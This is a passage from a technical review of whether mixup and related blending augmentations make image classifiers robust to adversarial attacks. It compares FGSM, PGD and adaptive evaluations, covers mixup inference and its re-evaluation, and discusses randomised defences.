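The proof is a counting argument. For $c = 2$, the possible gaps from −1 to 1 split into four windows of width 0.5. The gap at every point on the line falls in one of these windows, so at least one window accounts for a quarter of the line's length or less. When the gap changes at a constant rate, each window accounts for exactly a quarter.

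However, the theorem requires the classifier to fit every blend of every pair exactly, which is impossible if two lines cross at a point where their labels disagree. Yang and colleagues say they don't know whether an approximate fit comes close to the optimum. The solution also isn't unique. A classifier that swings from one class to the other three times at a constant rate has the same thickness on the line as one that swings once, but its first boundary is a sixth of the way along instead of halfway. Finally, the theorem covers only lines between training images, which an attacker has no reason to follow.

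### Thickness in trained networks

So the case for thickness has to rest on measurements. Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without weight decay, with standard weight decay, and with mixup plus a weaker weight decay. When they measured thickness in the direction of adversarial examples, the boundary was thickest with mixup and thinnest without weight decay. The order was the same on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Accuracy was also highest with mixup and lowest without weight decay on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and bad weather.

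However, robustness to corruption does not guarantee robustness to attack. In a separate test, a mixup network had a robust accuracy of only 2.0% against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Any thickness mixup adds to the boundary is far too little to stop a white-box attacker.

The link with robust accuracy comes from adversarial training, in experiments that involved no blending at all. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD at 8/255. They varied one thing at a time:

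- the initial learning rate;
- weight decay;
- a penalty on the absolute size of the weights;
- the point at which training stops;
- cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image.

Larger learning rates, stronger penalties, earlier stopping and larger cutout squares made the boundary thicker. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The pattern also held with a shorter schedule and a late drop in the learning rate.

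This shows that thickness and robustness are correlated, but doesn't establish that thickness causes robustness. Each of the five changes affects much else in the network, and Yang and colleagues didn't vary thickness alone. The two seem likely to share a cause. A network that trains for a long time with little regularisation tends to keep raising its scores on the training images, which thins the boundary. It also memorises its training perturbations, which lowers robust test accuracy.

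Their comparison with margin makes it more plausible that thickness accompanied robustness without causing it. The smallest margin was almost zero for every network, because a few images always lay extremely close to the boundary. The average margin, which they approximated along the direction of an attack, didn't separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones either. That approximation is the same as thickness with an upper level of 1 instead of 0.75, which makes it simply the distance to the boundary. The separation disappeared abruptly as the upper level rose from 0.9 to 1. If thickness mattered because it kept the boundary away from the images, that distance should have separated the networks at least as well. Perhaps thickness mainly reflected how overconfident the networks were.

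In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain real features of the target class. They attacked a source network, labelled each adversarial example with the wrong class that the attack had aimed for, and trained a new network on these images alone. If the new network does well on ordinary test images, the perturbations must contain such features, even if people can't see them. The new network was less accurate on those test images when the source network had a thicker boundary. Their tentative explanation was that perturbations against a more complicated boundary are closer to random.

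### Blending images with pure noise

Yang and colleagues used the idea of thickness to design noisy mixup. With probability one half, it replaces one of the two images in a blend with pure random noise, which has its own class, "NONE" (an eleventh class on CIFAR-10). They wanted the classifier's confidence to change gradually between real images and arbitrary distortions, as well as between one real image and another.

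They tested ResNet-18 networks with PGD and with a black-box transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a different network (here a ResNet-110) and tries them on the target. Both attacks took 20 steps. To check whether the extra class alone explained the result, they also trained a version that never blended noise with real images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Transfer, 8/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
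|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Mixup with a separate noise class | 95.3 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 25.7 | 11.7 |

Noisy mixup made the boundary thicker than ordinary mixup did, and blending with noise clearly helped beyond the effect of adding the extra class. But 11.7% accuracy is hardly better than the 10% a classifier would get by giving every image the same answer. Accuracy was much higher under the transfer attack mostly because the noisy mixup network has different weak points from the ResNet-110, and a white-box attacker finds them easily. On CIFAR-100, noisy mixup raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 0.0% to 1.5% and reduced standard accuracy from 78.3% to 72.2%. The larger ResNet-50 lost 3.8 points of standard accuracy instead of 6.1 and reached 4.3% robust accuracy under the same attack.

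The test conditions also favour the defence, because Yang and colleagues didn't report an adaptive attack, such as one that accounts for the "NONE" class. A stronger attack could only lower the white-box figures.

### Noise in the hidden layers

Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, combined blending and noise differently. Their method builds on manifold mixup, which blends the values inside a network instead of the images themselves. At each training step, the program picks a random layer from a chosen set, which may include the input. It runs two batches of images as far as that layer, blends the resulting values $h(x_i)$ and $h(x_j)$, and adds noise:

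$$\tilde{h} = (1 + \sigma_{\text{mult}}\,\xi_1) \odot \big(\lambda h(x_i) + (1-\lambda) h(x_j)\big) + \sigma_{\text{add}}\,\xi_2.$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are random, and the two values of $\sigma$ set the strength of the noise. The rest of the network processes $\tilde{h}$ as usual, and the method blends the labels in the ordinary way, with no class for noise. Without noise, the method is the same as manifold mixup, and if it can also blend only at the input, it is the same as mixup.

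Lim and colleagues expanded the loss for small blends and small noise, much as others had done for mixup. For two classes and independent additive noise of unit variance at the input, the noise adds a slope penalty of

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{add}}^2}{2n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

Like the Gaussian noise in the earlier comparison, this term weights slopes equally in every direction, but it shrinks at high confidence, as mixup's slope penalty does.

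They also proved that the training loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss under a small attack plus a smoothness term. The proof needs assumptions like those for mixup, and the noise enters only the smoothness term. The theorem's attack radius is the same as it would be for manifold mixup, so the theorem doesn't show that noise protects against larger perturbations.

In a two-dimensional toy problem, Noisy Feature Mixup produced a smoother boundary than either mixup or noise alone. Lim and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with white noise, which shifts every pixel at random, and with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs, were:

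| Training | Unaltered | White noise, level 0.3 | Salt and pepper, level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Ordinary with white noise | 94.4 | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| Mixup | 95.6 | 71.8 | 55.2 |
| CutMix | 96.3 | 32.4 | 54.7 |
| Manifold mixup | 95.7 | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 95.4 | 83.0 | 73.3 |

Some of the gain under white noise is expected because the network trained on similar noise, but the gain under salt-and-pepper noise is less expected. CutMix had the best standard accuracy and by far the worst accuracy under white noise, so different ways of blending can have opposite effects on robustness to noise. *ShuffleMix* (2023) later added the same kind of noise to another method of blending hidden features, which blends only some of them.

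Under seven-step PGD, Noisy Feature Mixup also did better than mixup and manifold mixup, neither of which gave a substantial improvement. Adversarial training did better still, but it lowered standard accuracy. Seven-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gain.

### When the blended label is wrong

Adding noise doesn't fix wrong labels, such as those on blends that land among samples of another class, a problem called manifold intrusion. Sohn and colleagues measured its effect on 38 small datasets with more than two classes and at most 20 features by dropping every blend whose nearest real sample belonged to neither of the two blended classes. Standard accuracy rose by more than one percentage point on 24 of the datasets and changed by less than that on the other 14.

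Their toy datasets without label conflicts show how far mixup can move the boundary. In one of them, class A has a point at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), and class B has many points at (−1, 0). The classifier is linear, its boundary passes through the origin, and its weight vector has a fixed length of 25, so training can only choose an angle:

| Training | Angle of the weights | Distance from boundary to nearest point |
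|---|---|---|
| Largest possible margin | 45° | 0.71 |
| Ordinary | about 40° | 0.64 |
| Mixup | 54° | 0.59 |

Mixup leaves the boundary closest to the data. The thickness is $\ln 7 / 25 \approx 0.08$ in all three rows because it depends only on the length of the weight vector. As the permitted length grows, ordinary training approaches 45°, but mixup does not.

The remedy that Sohn and colleagues propose, GenLabel, keeps the blended input and replaces its label. It first estimates, from the training data, how densely each class $c$ occupies each part of the input space. If $p_c(\tilde{x})$ is the estimated density of class $c$ at the blend, the new label gives that class the weight

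$$\tilde{y}_c = \frac{p_c(\tilde{x})}{\sum_{c'} p_{c'}(\tilde{x})}.$$

A blend that lands among samples of a third class gets that class's label. In the example above, GenLabel reaches 45°. Because the density estimates can be wrong, Sohn and colleagues also allow a weighted average of the new and old labels.

GenLabel is hard to reconcile with the idea that thick boundaries cause robustness. Suppose two classes follow bell curves centred at 0 and 1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Mixup labels a blend at 0.7 as 70% class 1, while GenLabel labels it as 99.3% class 1. In a classifier that matched mixup's labels, the gap between the two class probabilities would grow from 0 to 0.75 over a distance of 0.375. In one that matched GenLabel's, it would do so over only 0.078. The boundary is at 0.5 in both cases, but GenLabel makes it almost five times thinner.

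Even so, GenLabel did not make classifiers easier to attack in the published tests. Sohn and colleagues proved a bound on the loss under attack that is tighter than mixup's but covers a smaller radius. When both classes are equally spread out, the radius has a factor of 1/4 instead of mixup's 1/3. Under FGSM, GenLabel raised the robust accuracy of logistic regression by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points over mixup on 16 small datasets. Sohn and colleagues chose those 16 from a set of 109 because GenLabel did best on them.

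The effect was small on images. Sohn and colleagues estimated the densities from the network's hidden features and tested with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 16.9% with ordinary training, 11.7% with mixup and 14.3% with mixup and GenLabel, so GenLabel recovered about half of what mixup had lost. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 17.2%, 18.4% and 19.6%, in the same order. Ordinary networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the limit here was probably much smaller.

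## Does training on blended inputs stop an attack by itself?

Blending reduces the errors that a one-step attack causes and gives some protection against adversarial examples built on another network. It gives almost no protection against an attacker who has the network's parameters and takes ten steps instead of one. The first published test of mixup included all three results.

### The original ImageNet test

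Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. They attacked the networks with FGSM and I-FGSM, an iterative version that takes ten equal steps and resembles PGD without the random start. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255. For the white-box test, they attacked one ordinary network and the mixup network directly. For the black-box test, they built adversarial examples on one ordinary network and tried them on the other two networks. The table gives the error rates in per cent. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

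| Attack | Top-1, ordinary | Top-1, mixup | Top-5, ordinary | Top-5, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7 | 75.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| White-box I-FGSM | 99.9 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
| Transferred FGSM | 57.0 | 46.0 | 24.8 | 17.4 |
| Transferred I-FGSM | 57.3 | 40.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

Zhang and colleagues described the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM. That figure is the ratio of the two networks' accuracies under attack, which were 24.8% for the mixup network and 9.3% for the ordinary one. The ratio is large mainly because the ordinary network's accuracy is so low. The same calculation would make mixup four times more robust to white-box I-FGSM, because it classified 0.4% of the images correctly instead of 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues didn't make that claim, and said that neither network was robust to that attack.

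Top-5 error under the iterative attack was 2.4 points higher with mixup, which also counts against a partial benefit. If mixup had made the attack harder without stopping it, the correct class should have stayed nearer the top of the ranking.

### More steps on CIFAR

*Mixup Inference*, which is mainly about blending inputs at prediction time, also includes results for ResNet-50 networks trained with plain mixup ($\alpha = 1$). The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, on 1,000 random test images from each dataset. The accuracies in per cent were:

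| Dataset | Unaltered | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | Targeted, 10 to 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 | at most 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 | at most 1 |

Ten steps are enough to cause nearly all of the loss in accuracy. The comparison has no row for ordinary training, so it can't show how much of the remaining 3% to 5% comes from mixup, but the last column suggests that even this remainder isn't real robustness. Any perturbation that succeeds in a targeted attack also counts as a success for an untargeted one, so a perfect untargeted attack would leave the network with no more accuracy than the targeted attack does. Here the untargeted attack left more, so it must have missed adversarial examples within the budget.

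Against a network that combined blending with adversarial training, the untargeted attack was the stronger one, as usual. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% under ten untargeted steps and 65.6% under ten targeted steps. The untargeted attack seems to have been particularly ineffective against the plain mixup network, perhaps because increasing the cross-entropy of the right class gave it a poor direction.

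### Blending in the hidden layers

Manifold mixup blends at a randomly chosen layer in each training step, and this random choice seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues had tried blending at one fixed layer, and the benefit for standard accuracy mostly shrank with depth. On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered images was 5.5% with ordinary training, 4.2% with blended images, 4.4% with blending before the first block of layers, and 6.0% with blending before the fourth.

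Under FGSM, manifold mixup appears to be a strong defence. *Manifold Mixup* (2018) reports these accuracies in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 21.5 |
| Manifold mixup ($\alpha = 2$) | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| Adversarial training with seven-step PGD | 56.1 | 72.8 |

On CIFAR-10, manifold mixup beat adversarial training, the standard defence, by more than 21 points while adding almost no computation to training. But the same article reports that manifold mixup did not significantly improve robustness to PGD. Lim and colleagues later found the same with seven-step PGD.

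According to the article, one reason to expect this failure is that an attacker isn't limited to the directions in which manifold mixup trains. The article's hypothesis was that the extra training points might happen to overlap with possible adversarial examples and so provide some defence. If they do overlap, they cover far more of the examples that FGSM finds than of those that PGD finds.

### Choosing what to blend

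CutMix pastes a random rectangle, so it can paste only a patch of sky from a bird photograph and still label the blend partly "bird". Saliency-guided methods are designed to avoid this by estimating which parts of an image matter most for recognising it, then choosing a blend that keeps those parts.

SaliencyMix, the simplest of them, cuts out the region around the most salient pixel of one image and pastes it at the same place in a second image (Naveed, Anwar and colleagues, 2021, *Survey*). The pasted region can cover the object in the second image. Puzzle Mix divides both images into regions and solves an optimisation problem to decide which image each region should come from and where to move salient regions, so that the result keeps as much salient content as possible from both.

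AutoMix learns the blend instead of calculating it from a fixed rule. A small additional network, the mix block, compares the internal features of the two images and outputs a mask that gives the share of each image at each point. These features come from a running average of the classifier, and the mix block trains together with the classifier. To keep the mask consistent with the label, AutoMix adds the penalty

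$$\ell_\lambda = \gamma \max\Big(\Big|\lambda - \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} s_{hw}\Big| - \tau,\; 0\Big),$$

where $s_{hw}$ is the share of the first image at one point of the mask, $\gamma$ sets the strength and $\tau$ is a tolerance. For example, with $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a mask that averages 0.65 costs nothing, while one that averages 0.5 costs $0.1\gamma$. AdAutoMix goes further and trains the mask generator to produce blends that the classifier finds difficult. "Adversarial" in its full name refers to this contest, not to small perturbations of an image.

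These methods all aim to produce useful training images. None of them searches for the small change that most increases the loss, so there is no strong reason to expect robustness to an attacker who does. Most of their published attack results use FGSM, a one-step attack. *AutoMix* (2021) and *Adversarial AutoMixup* (2023) both report lower error than earlier blending methods under white-box FGSM at 8/255. *Adversarial AutoMixup* cites the original mixup test as its model, but doubles the perturbation budget and keeps only the one-step attack.

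*Puzzle Mix* (2020) is more informative because it includes PGD, although only for variants that add adversarial perturbations to the blends. With a large network on CIFAR-100, the errors in per cent were:

| Variant | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle Mix (adv) | 16.0 | 47.2 | 90.2 |
| Puzzle Mix (fgsm) | 16.4 | 43.2 | 91.2 |

Even when training included adversarial perturbations, PGD fooled these networks on about nine images in ten. The second variant has lower error than the first under FGSM but higher error under PGD.

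### The 2026 comparison

In *S²-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, following the AdAutoMix test. Their own method mostly avoids combining different photographs. It takes salient patches from an image at two sizes, blends each with 20% of a fractal pattern, rotates the salient part and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches to full size and blends their average back into the same image, which keeps its original label. Training switches at random between this procedure, mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix (which shrinks one whole image and pastes it into another).

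| Method | Standard accuracy (%) | FGSM error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45 | 88.24 |
| FMix (irregular masks) | 78.91 | 88.35 |
| Puzzle Mix | 79.96 | 80.52 |
| AutoMix | 80.02 | 82.67 |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55 | 75.66 |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74 | 72.52 |

Even with the best method, the network still misclassified almost three quarters of the images under the weakest of the standard gradient attacks. The method's lead over AdAutoMix is 3.1 points under FGSM and 1.2 points on unaltered images. Part of the FGSM lead may come from ordinary accuracy, since an image that a network gets wrong without an attack usually counts as an error under attack too.

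Four of the five older methods also have lower standard accuracy here than in the article's main comparison, where AutoMix reaches 82.04% and AdAutoMix 82.32% with the same kind of network. CutMix's accuracy is higher here (79.45% instead of 78.17%), and S²-FracMix's is 82.74% in both. The robustness figures for the older methods therefore seem to come from different training runs, and a three-point gap between them and the new method is weak evidence.

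Islam and colleagues support their result with a Taylor expansion. In it, the fractals add a penalty proportional to $\lambda^2/6$ on the curvature of the loss, where $\lambda$ is now the fractal's share of a patch. With a share of 0.2, the factor is 1/150. They take the larger gains under corruption and FGSM as confirmation. However, this penalty, like the one for Gaussian noise, averages over random patterns, which an attacker doesn't use. The derivation also assumes that fractal patterns average to zero. *InstructMixup* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges that the average isn't zero and moves it into a different term.

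### What an FGSM-only test can show

Like any attack, FGSM gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. CutMix's error of 88.24% means that its robust accuracy is at most 11.76% at that budget, but a low FGSM error may only mean that the attack's single step failed to find the adversarial examples. For S²-FracMix the bound is 27.5%, and the results for manifold mixup and Puzzle Mix suggest that its true robust accuracy is far lower.

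Rankings under FGSM aren't reliable either. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) collected published FGSM errors and found them inconclusive. On CIFAR-100, the best methods were those that average pixels or features, including mixup, manifold mixup and AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single image. On ImageNet, the best was SaliencyMix, which cuts and pastes instead of averaging. One article also reported visibly lower FGSM errors for mixup than the others did. General descriptions of blending often don't specify an attack. Naveed and colleagues, for example, list robustness to adversarial examples among its benefits without naming one.

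*k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport* (2021), which matches groups of images before blending them, gives one reason researchers still use FGSM. It explains that iterative PGD attacks are much more effective, "making performance improvements seem less relevant in practice". This is a reason to doubt the improvements rather than to avoid PGD, because an attacker who can compute one gradient can compute ten, which takes a fraction of a second per image on ordinary hardware.

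A better argument for FGSM is that it measures how smooth a network is near its data. That can be useful to know, but it doesn't measure security. Evaluators in neighbouring fields now use stronger attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), an article on privacy, uses AutoAttack and repeats the advice to try diverse and adaptive attacks and to check that they have converged. A full AutoAttack run may not always be necessary. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared it with a combination of FGSM and PGD across many ways of training and designing image classifiers, and nearly all conclusions stayed the same. In two set-ups, an improvement appeared only under the weaker combination of FGSM and PGD, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

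### Examples made on another network

The transferred attacks in the ImageNet test are the best evidence for blending. In other experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-101 misclassified about 21% to 22% of unaltered images with or without mixup, so transferred I-FGSM examples added roughly 35 percentage points of error to the ordinary network but only about 20 to the mixup network. This difference could matter in practice because attackers who can't inspect a model often have to rely on transfer.

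The test favoured mixup in one respect. The adversarial examples came from an ordinary network, and networks trained the same way probably share more weak points. The second ordinary network had the same architecture and training as the source, while the mixup network was trained differently. Some of mixup's advantage may come only from this difference, and an attacker could remove that part by training a mixup network to use as the source. The large gap between noisy mixup's accuracy on transferred attacks and on white-box attacks also suggests this.

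*Manifold attack* (2020) made a similar comparison, using FGSM examples from a separate, ordinarily trained network and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. Mixup had a lower error than ordinary training on both unaltered and adversarial images. The article then added an attack stage to mixup that searches for more damaging blends. A moderate setting reduced the error on adversarial examples by about 5 more points and slightly improved standard accuracy. A stronger setting reduced the adversarial error by about 13 points but lowered standard accuracy by about half a point. CutMix's error on adversarial examples was roughly 5 points higher than plain mixup's. These gains have the same limitation as before, because the adversarial examples again came from an ordinary network.

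### Why the gain disappears with more steps

FGSM's single step works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same along the way. Suppose an image has just two pixels, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes to them as fractions of the budget, each between −1 and 1. Let the right class lead the wrong one by

$$m = 1 - 0.6\,\delta_1 + 0.2\,\delta_2 - \delta_1\delta_2.$$

The attack succeeds when $m$ falls below zero. At the original image, raising the first pixel and lowering the second both reduce the lead, so FGSM jumps to (1, −1). There the lead is 1.2, which is more than at the start. An iterative attack that moves a quarter of the budget at a time, like the PGD attack on the CIFAR networks above, does much better:

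| Step | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | Lead $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.20 |

The first step makes the same mistake as FGSM. But once $\delta_1$ exceeds 0.2, the slope for the second pixel changes sign, and the next gradient corrects the error. This classifier would count as robust in an FGSM test even though an adversarial example lies well within the budget.

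Blending could plausibly produce this behaviour, because it allows a network to have a gentle slope at the image and a much steeper one a short distance away in a direction that no blend follows. The published error rates fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they don't show how the gradient changes along the attack.

This is gradient masking in the broad sense, because the gradient at the original image misleads a one-step attacker while adversarial examples still exist. The results do not match the severe form, in which gradients are useless to every attacker. In the ImageNet test, I-FGSM did more damage than FGSM, and white-box attacks did more than transferred ones, so two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed are absent. The gradients of a mixup network remain good enough for ten small steps to succeed almost every time. The only evidence that a longer search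 can also get stuck is the few per cent of images that survive untargeted PGD, most of which are then misclassified under targeted PGD.

A real gain in robustness mostly survives a stronger attack, as adversarial training shows. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so it kept about four fifths of its FGSM accuracy. The mixup network on ImageNet fell from 24.8% to 0.4%, keeping less than a fiftieth. The second Puzzle Mix variant fell from 56.8% to 8.8%, keeping less than a sixth, even though its training included adversarial perturbations. The datasets and budgets differ, but that can't easily explain gaps this large.

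Blending could still produce a small real gain alongside the misleading gradient. If mixup moved the nearest adversarial example from 0.5/255 to 1/255 away, an attack would need twice the perturbation to fool the network, but an attack at 8/255 would still succeed every time. Strong attacks at several small perturbation limits could detect such a change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests a different defence this way, running AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. For blending, the closest evidence is the AutoAttack results of Sohn and colleagues, whose perturbation limit was probably small. Compared with ordinary training, mixup lost 5.2 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gained 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Any real effect of blending at small perturbation limits is therefore much smaller than the FGSM results suggest,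 and it can go in either direction.

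## Does blending inputs at prediction time help?

Mixup inference blends an incoming image with clean images before the network classifies it. The aim is to shrink any adversarial perturbation enough that a network that resists only very small ones can withstand it. This worked well against attackers who didn't know about the blending, but almost all of the gain disappeared when an attack took it into account.

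### How mixup inference works

*Mixup Inference* describes the method for networks that already behave roughly linearly between images because they trained on blends. To classify an image $x$, the program:

1. picks a random clean image $x_s$ as a partner;
2. forms the blend $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_s$, with a fixed $\lambda$;
3. runs the network on the blend;
4. repeats this $N$ times with new partners and averages the outputs.

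The published experiments used $N = 30$. If an attacker has added a perturbation $\delta$ to a clean image $x_0$, the blend is

$$\lambda(x_0+\delta) + (1-\lambda)x_s = \underbrace{\lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)x_s}_{\text{a clean blend}} + \lambda\delta.$$

According to the article, blending weakens the attack in two ways. It scales the perturbation $\delta$ by $\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.6$ a budget of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255. It also places the perturbation on a random blend instead of the image the attacker designed it for.

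The partners can come from the class that the network predicts for $x$ or from the other classes. Suppose there are ten classes, $\lambda = 0.6$ and the network is perfectly linear between clean images. Leaving out the effect of the perturbation itself, the average outputs are:

| Input | Partners | True class | Wrongly predicted class | Each remaining class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Predicted class | 1 | – | 0 |
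| Unaltered | Other classes | 0.6 | – | 0.044 |
| Adversarial | Predicted class | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Other classes | 0.644 | 0 | 0.044 |

Blending an input with images from its predicted class doesn't change the output for an unaltered image, but it adds to the output for the wrong class when the input is adversarial. Blending with images from other classes lowers the confidence on unaltered images but adds nothing to the output for the wrong class, so it corrects more errors. The first method is better at detecting attacks, which it does by measuring how far the output for the predicted class falls after blending. A combined version uses the first method to detect attacks and the second to classify any flagged images.

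Blending shrinks the evidence for the true class along with the perturbation, which limits the benefit. With partners from other classes, the true class's lead falls from 1 to 0.644, while the perturbation falls to 0.6 times its original strength. If the perturbation's effect were proportional to its size and the same on every base image, blending would correct the answer only where the wrong class had led by less than about 0.07. Iterative attacks often produce much larger leads. Most of the benefit must therefore come from the perturbation working less well on other base images, but an attacker who knows about the blending can design a perturbation that works on many blends at once.

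### The original results

The main test used oblivious PGD attacks, which target the network without mixup inference, at a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Interpolated adversarial training, in the lower half, trains on blends of adversarial examples as well as blends of unaltered images.

| Training | Change at prediction time | Unaltered | 200-step PGD |
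|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mixup inference | 81.6 | 6.1 |
| Mixup | None | 93.8 | 3.1 |
| Mixup | Random crop and resize | 83.3 | 28.3 |
| Mixup | Mixup inference | 83.9 | 18.3 |
| Mixup | Combined version | 82.9 | 30.7 |
| Interpolated adversarial | None | 89.7 | 42.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Gaussian noise | 84.7 | 53.5 |
| Interpolated adversarial | Random crop and resize | 83.9 | 60.3 |
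| Interpolated adversarial | Mixup inference | 84.2 | 63.3 |

Mixup inference raised robust accuracy by 20.8 points on the strongest network but lowered standard accuracy by 5.5 points. It helped a network with ordinary training much less, which supports the claim that the method relies on networks behaving linearly between images.

However, random cropping achieved nearly the same gain without any partner images, and it beat basic mixup inference by 10 points on the plain mixup network. Even Gaussian noise recovered 11 points on the strongest network. An oblivious attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact input, so almost any change to that input can make the perturbation fail.

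### The re-evaluation

*Mixup Inference* also includes an adaptive test, in which the strongest system was roughly 57% accurate. Tramèr and colleagues considered this suspiciously close to the accuracy under an oblivious attack, because an attacker who knows the defence should almost always do much better than one who doesn't. They found that the paper described the adaptive attack in two different ways. The released code averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks that were each ineffective against the defence, and there is little reason to expect the average to work better.

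Tramèr and colleagues instead attacked the complete system, with the blending included in the calculation. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same network without mixup inference:

| Attack on the strongest system | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Oblivious | 63.3 |
| Original adaptive test | about 57 |
| Attack that includes the blending | 43.9 |

They thought a longer attack would probably lower the figure further, but with blending each attempt took a lot of computation. The remaining gain of 1.4 points is therefore an optimistic estimate, and it could be sampling error because it is so small. To get this gain, the defender loses 5.5 points of standard accuracy and runs the network 30 times per image.

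The general principle is that an evaluation has to attack the prediction that the system actually outputs. For mixup inference, this is the average over many partners, which approaches a fixed function of the image as the number of partners grows:

$$F_{\text{MI}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\big[F(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x_s)\big].$$

If the network $F$ has usable gradients, so does this average. Choosing partners at random makes any single gradient estimate noisy, but someone who knows how the system works can still estimate the average.

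### Does randomness itself protect a classifier?

Athalye and colleagues found the same mistake in an earlier defence, which randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had tested it against attacks on a small set of fixed random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to those patterns, and broke the defence by considering the whole range of random transformations.

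Attackers can break many random defences without explicitly averaging over the randomness. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, revisited five published defences that others had broken with such averaging. Ordinary iterative attacks without it still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Each step of these attacks uses a new random draw, so a long attack averages over the draws anyway. Two of the five defences were the sources of the random-resizing baselines in *Mixup Inference*, so doing slightly better than those baselines was always weak evidence of robustness.

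Defences with more randomness have another problem. They disturb ordinary inputs too, so designers train the network to tolerate the disturbance and average its outputs, and both steps remove some of the protection. Gao and colleagues proved this in a simple setting where each input is a single number, centred on −1 for one class and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds a random shift that averages 1. If the shift also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker may move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these percentages:

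| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, with retraining | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random shift appears to help until retraining and voting remove the gain. The last column multiplies the other two and counts all inputs, and by that measure the random shift never helps. The setting is far simpler than image classification, and the theorem doesn't cover mixup inference directly. But mixup inference also averages over many draws and uses a network trained to cope with blends.

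Randomness can even help an attacker who is free to try again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that if a random classifier resists an adversarial image with probability $p$, it resists it $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. With $p = 0.9$, the classifier has about a 35% chance of answering correctly all ten times in ten attempts. A classifier with fixed random draws gives the same answer every time, so repeating the attempt doesn't help the attacker. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes altering a classifier's output to mislead black-box attackers, and prefers a deterministic version for a similar reason.

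Lucas and colleagues also fixed the random draws in three defences and attacked both the random and fixed versions. For randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five copies. The robustness therefore came from averaging over nearby points rather than from randomness.

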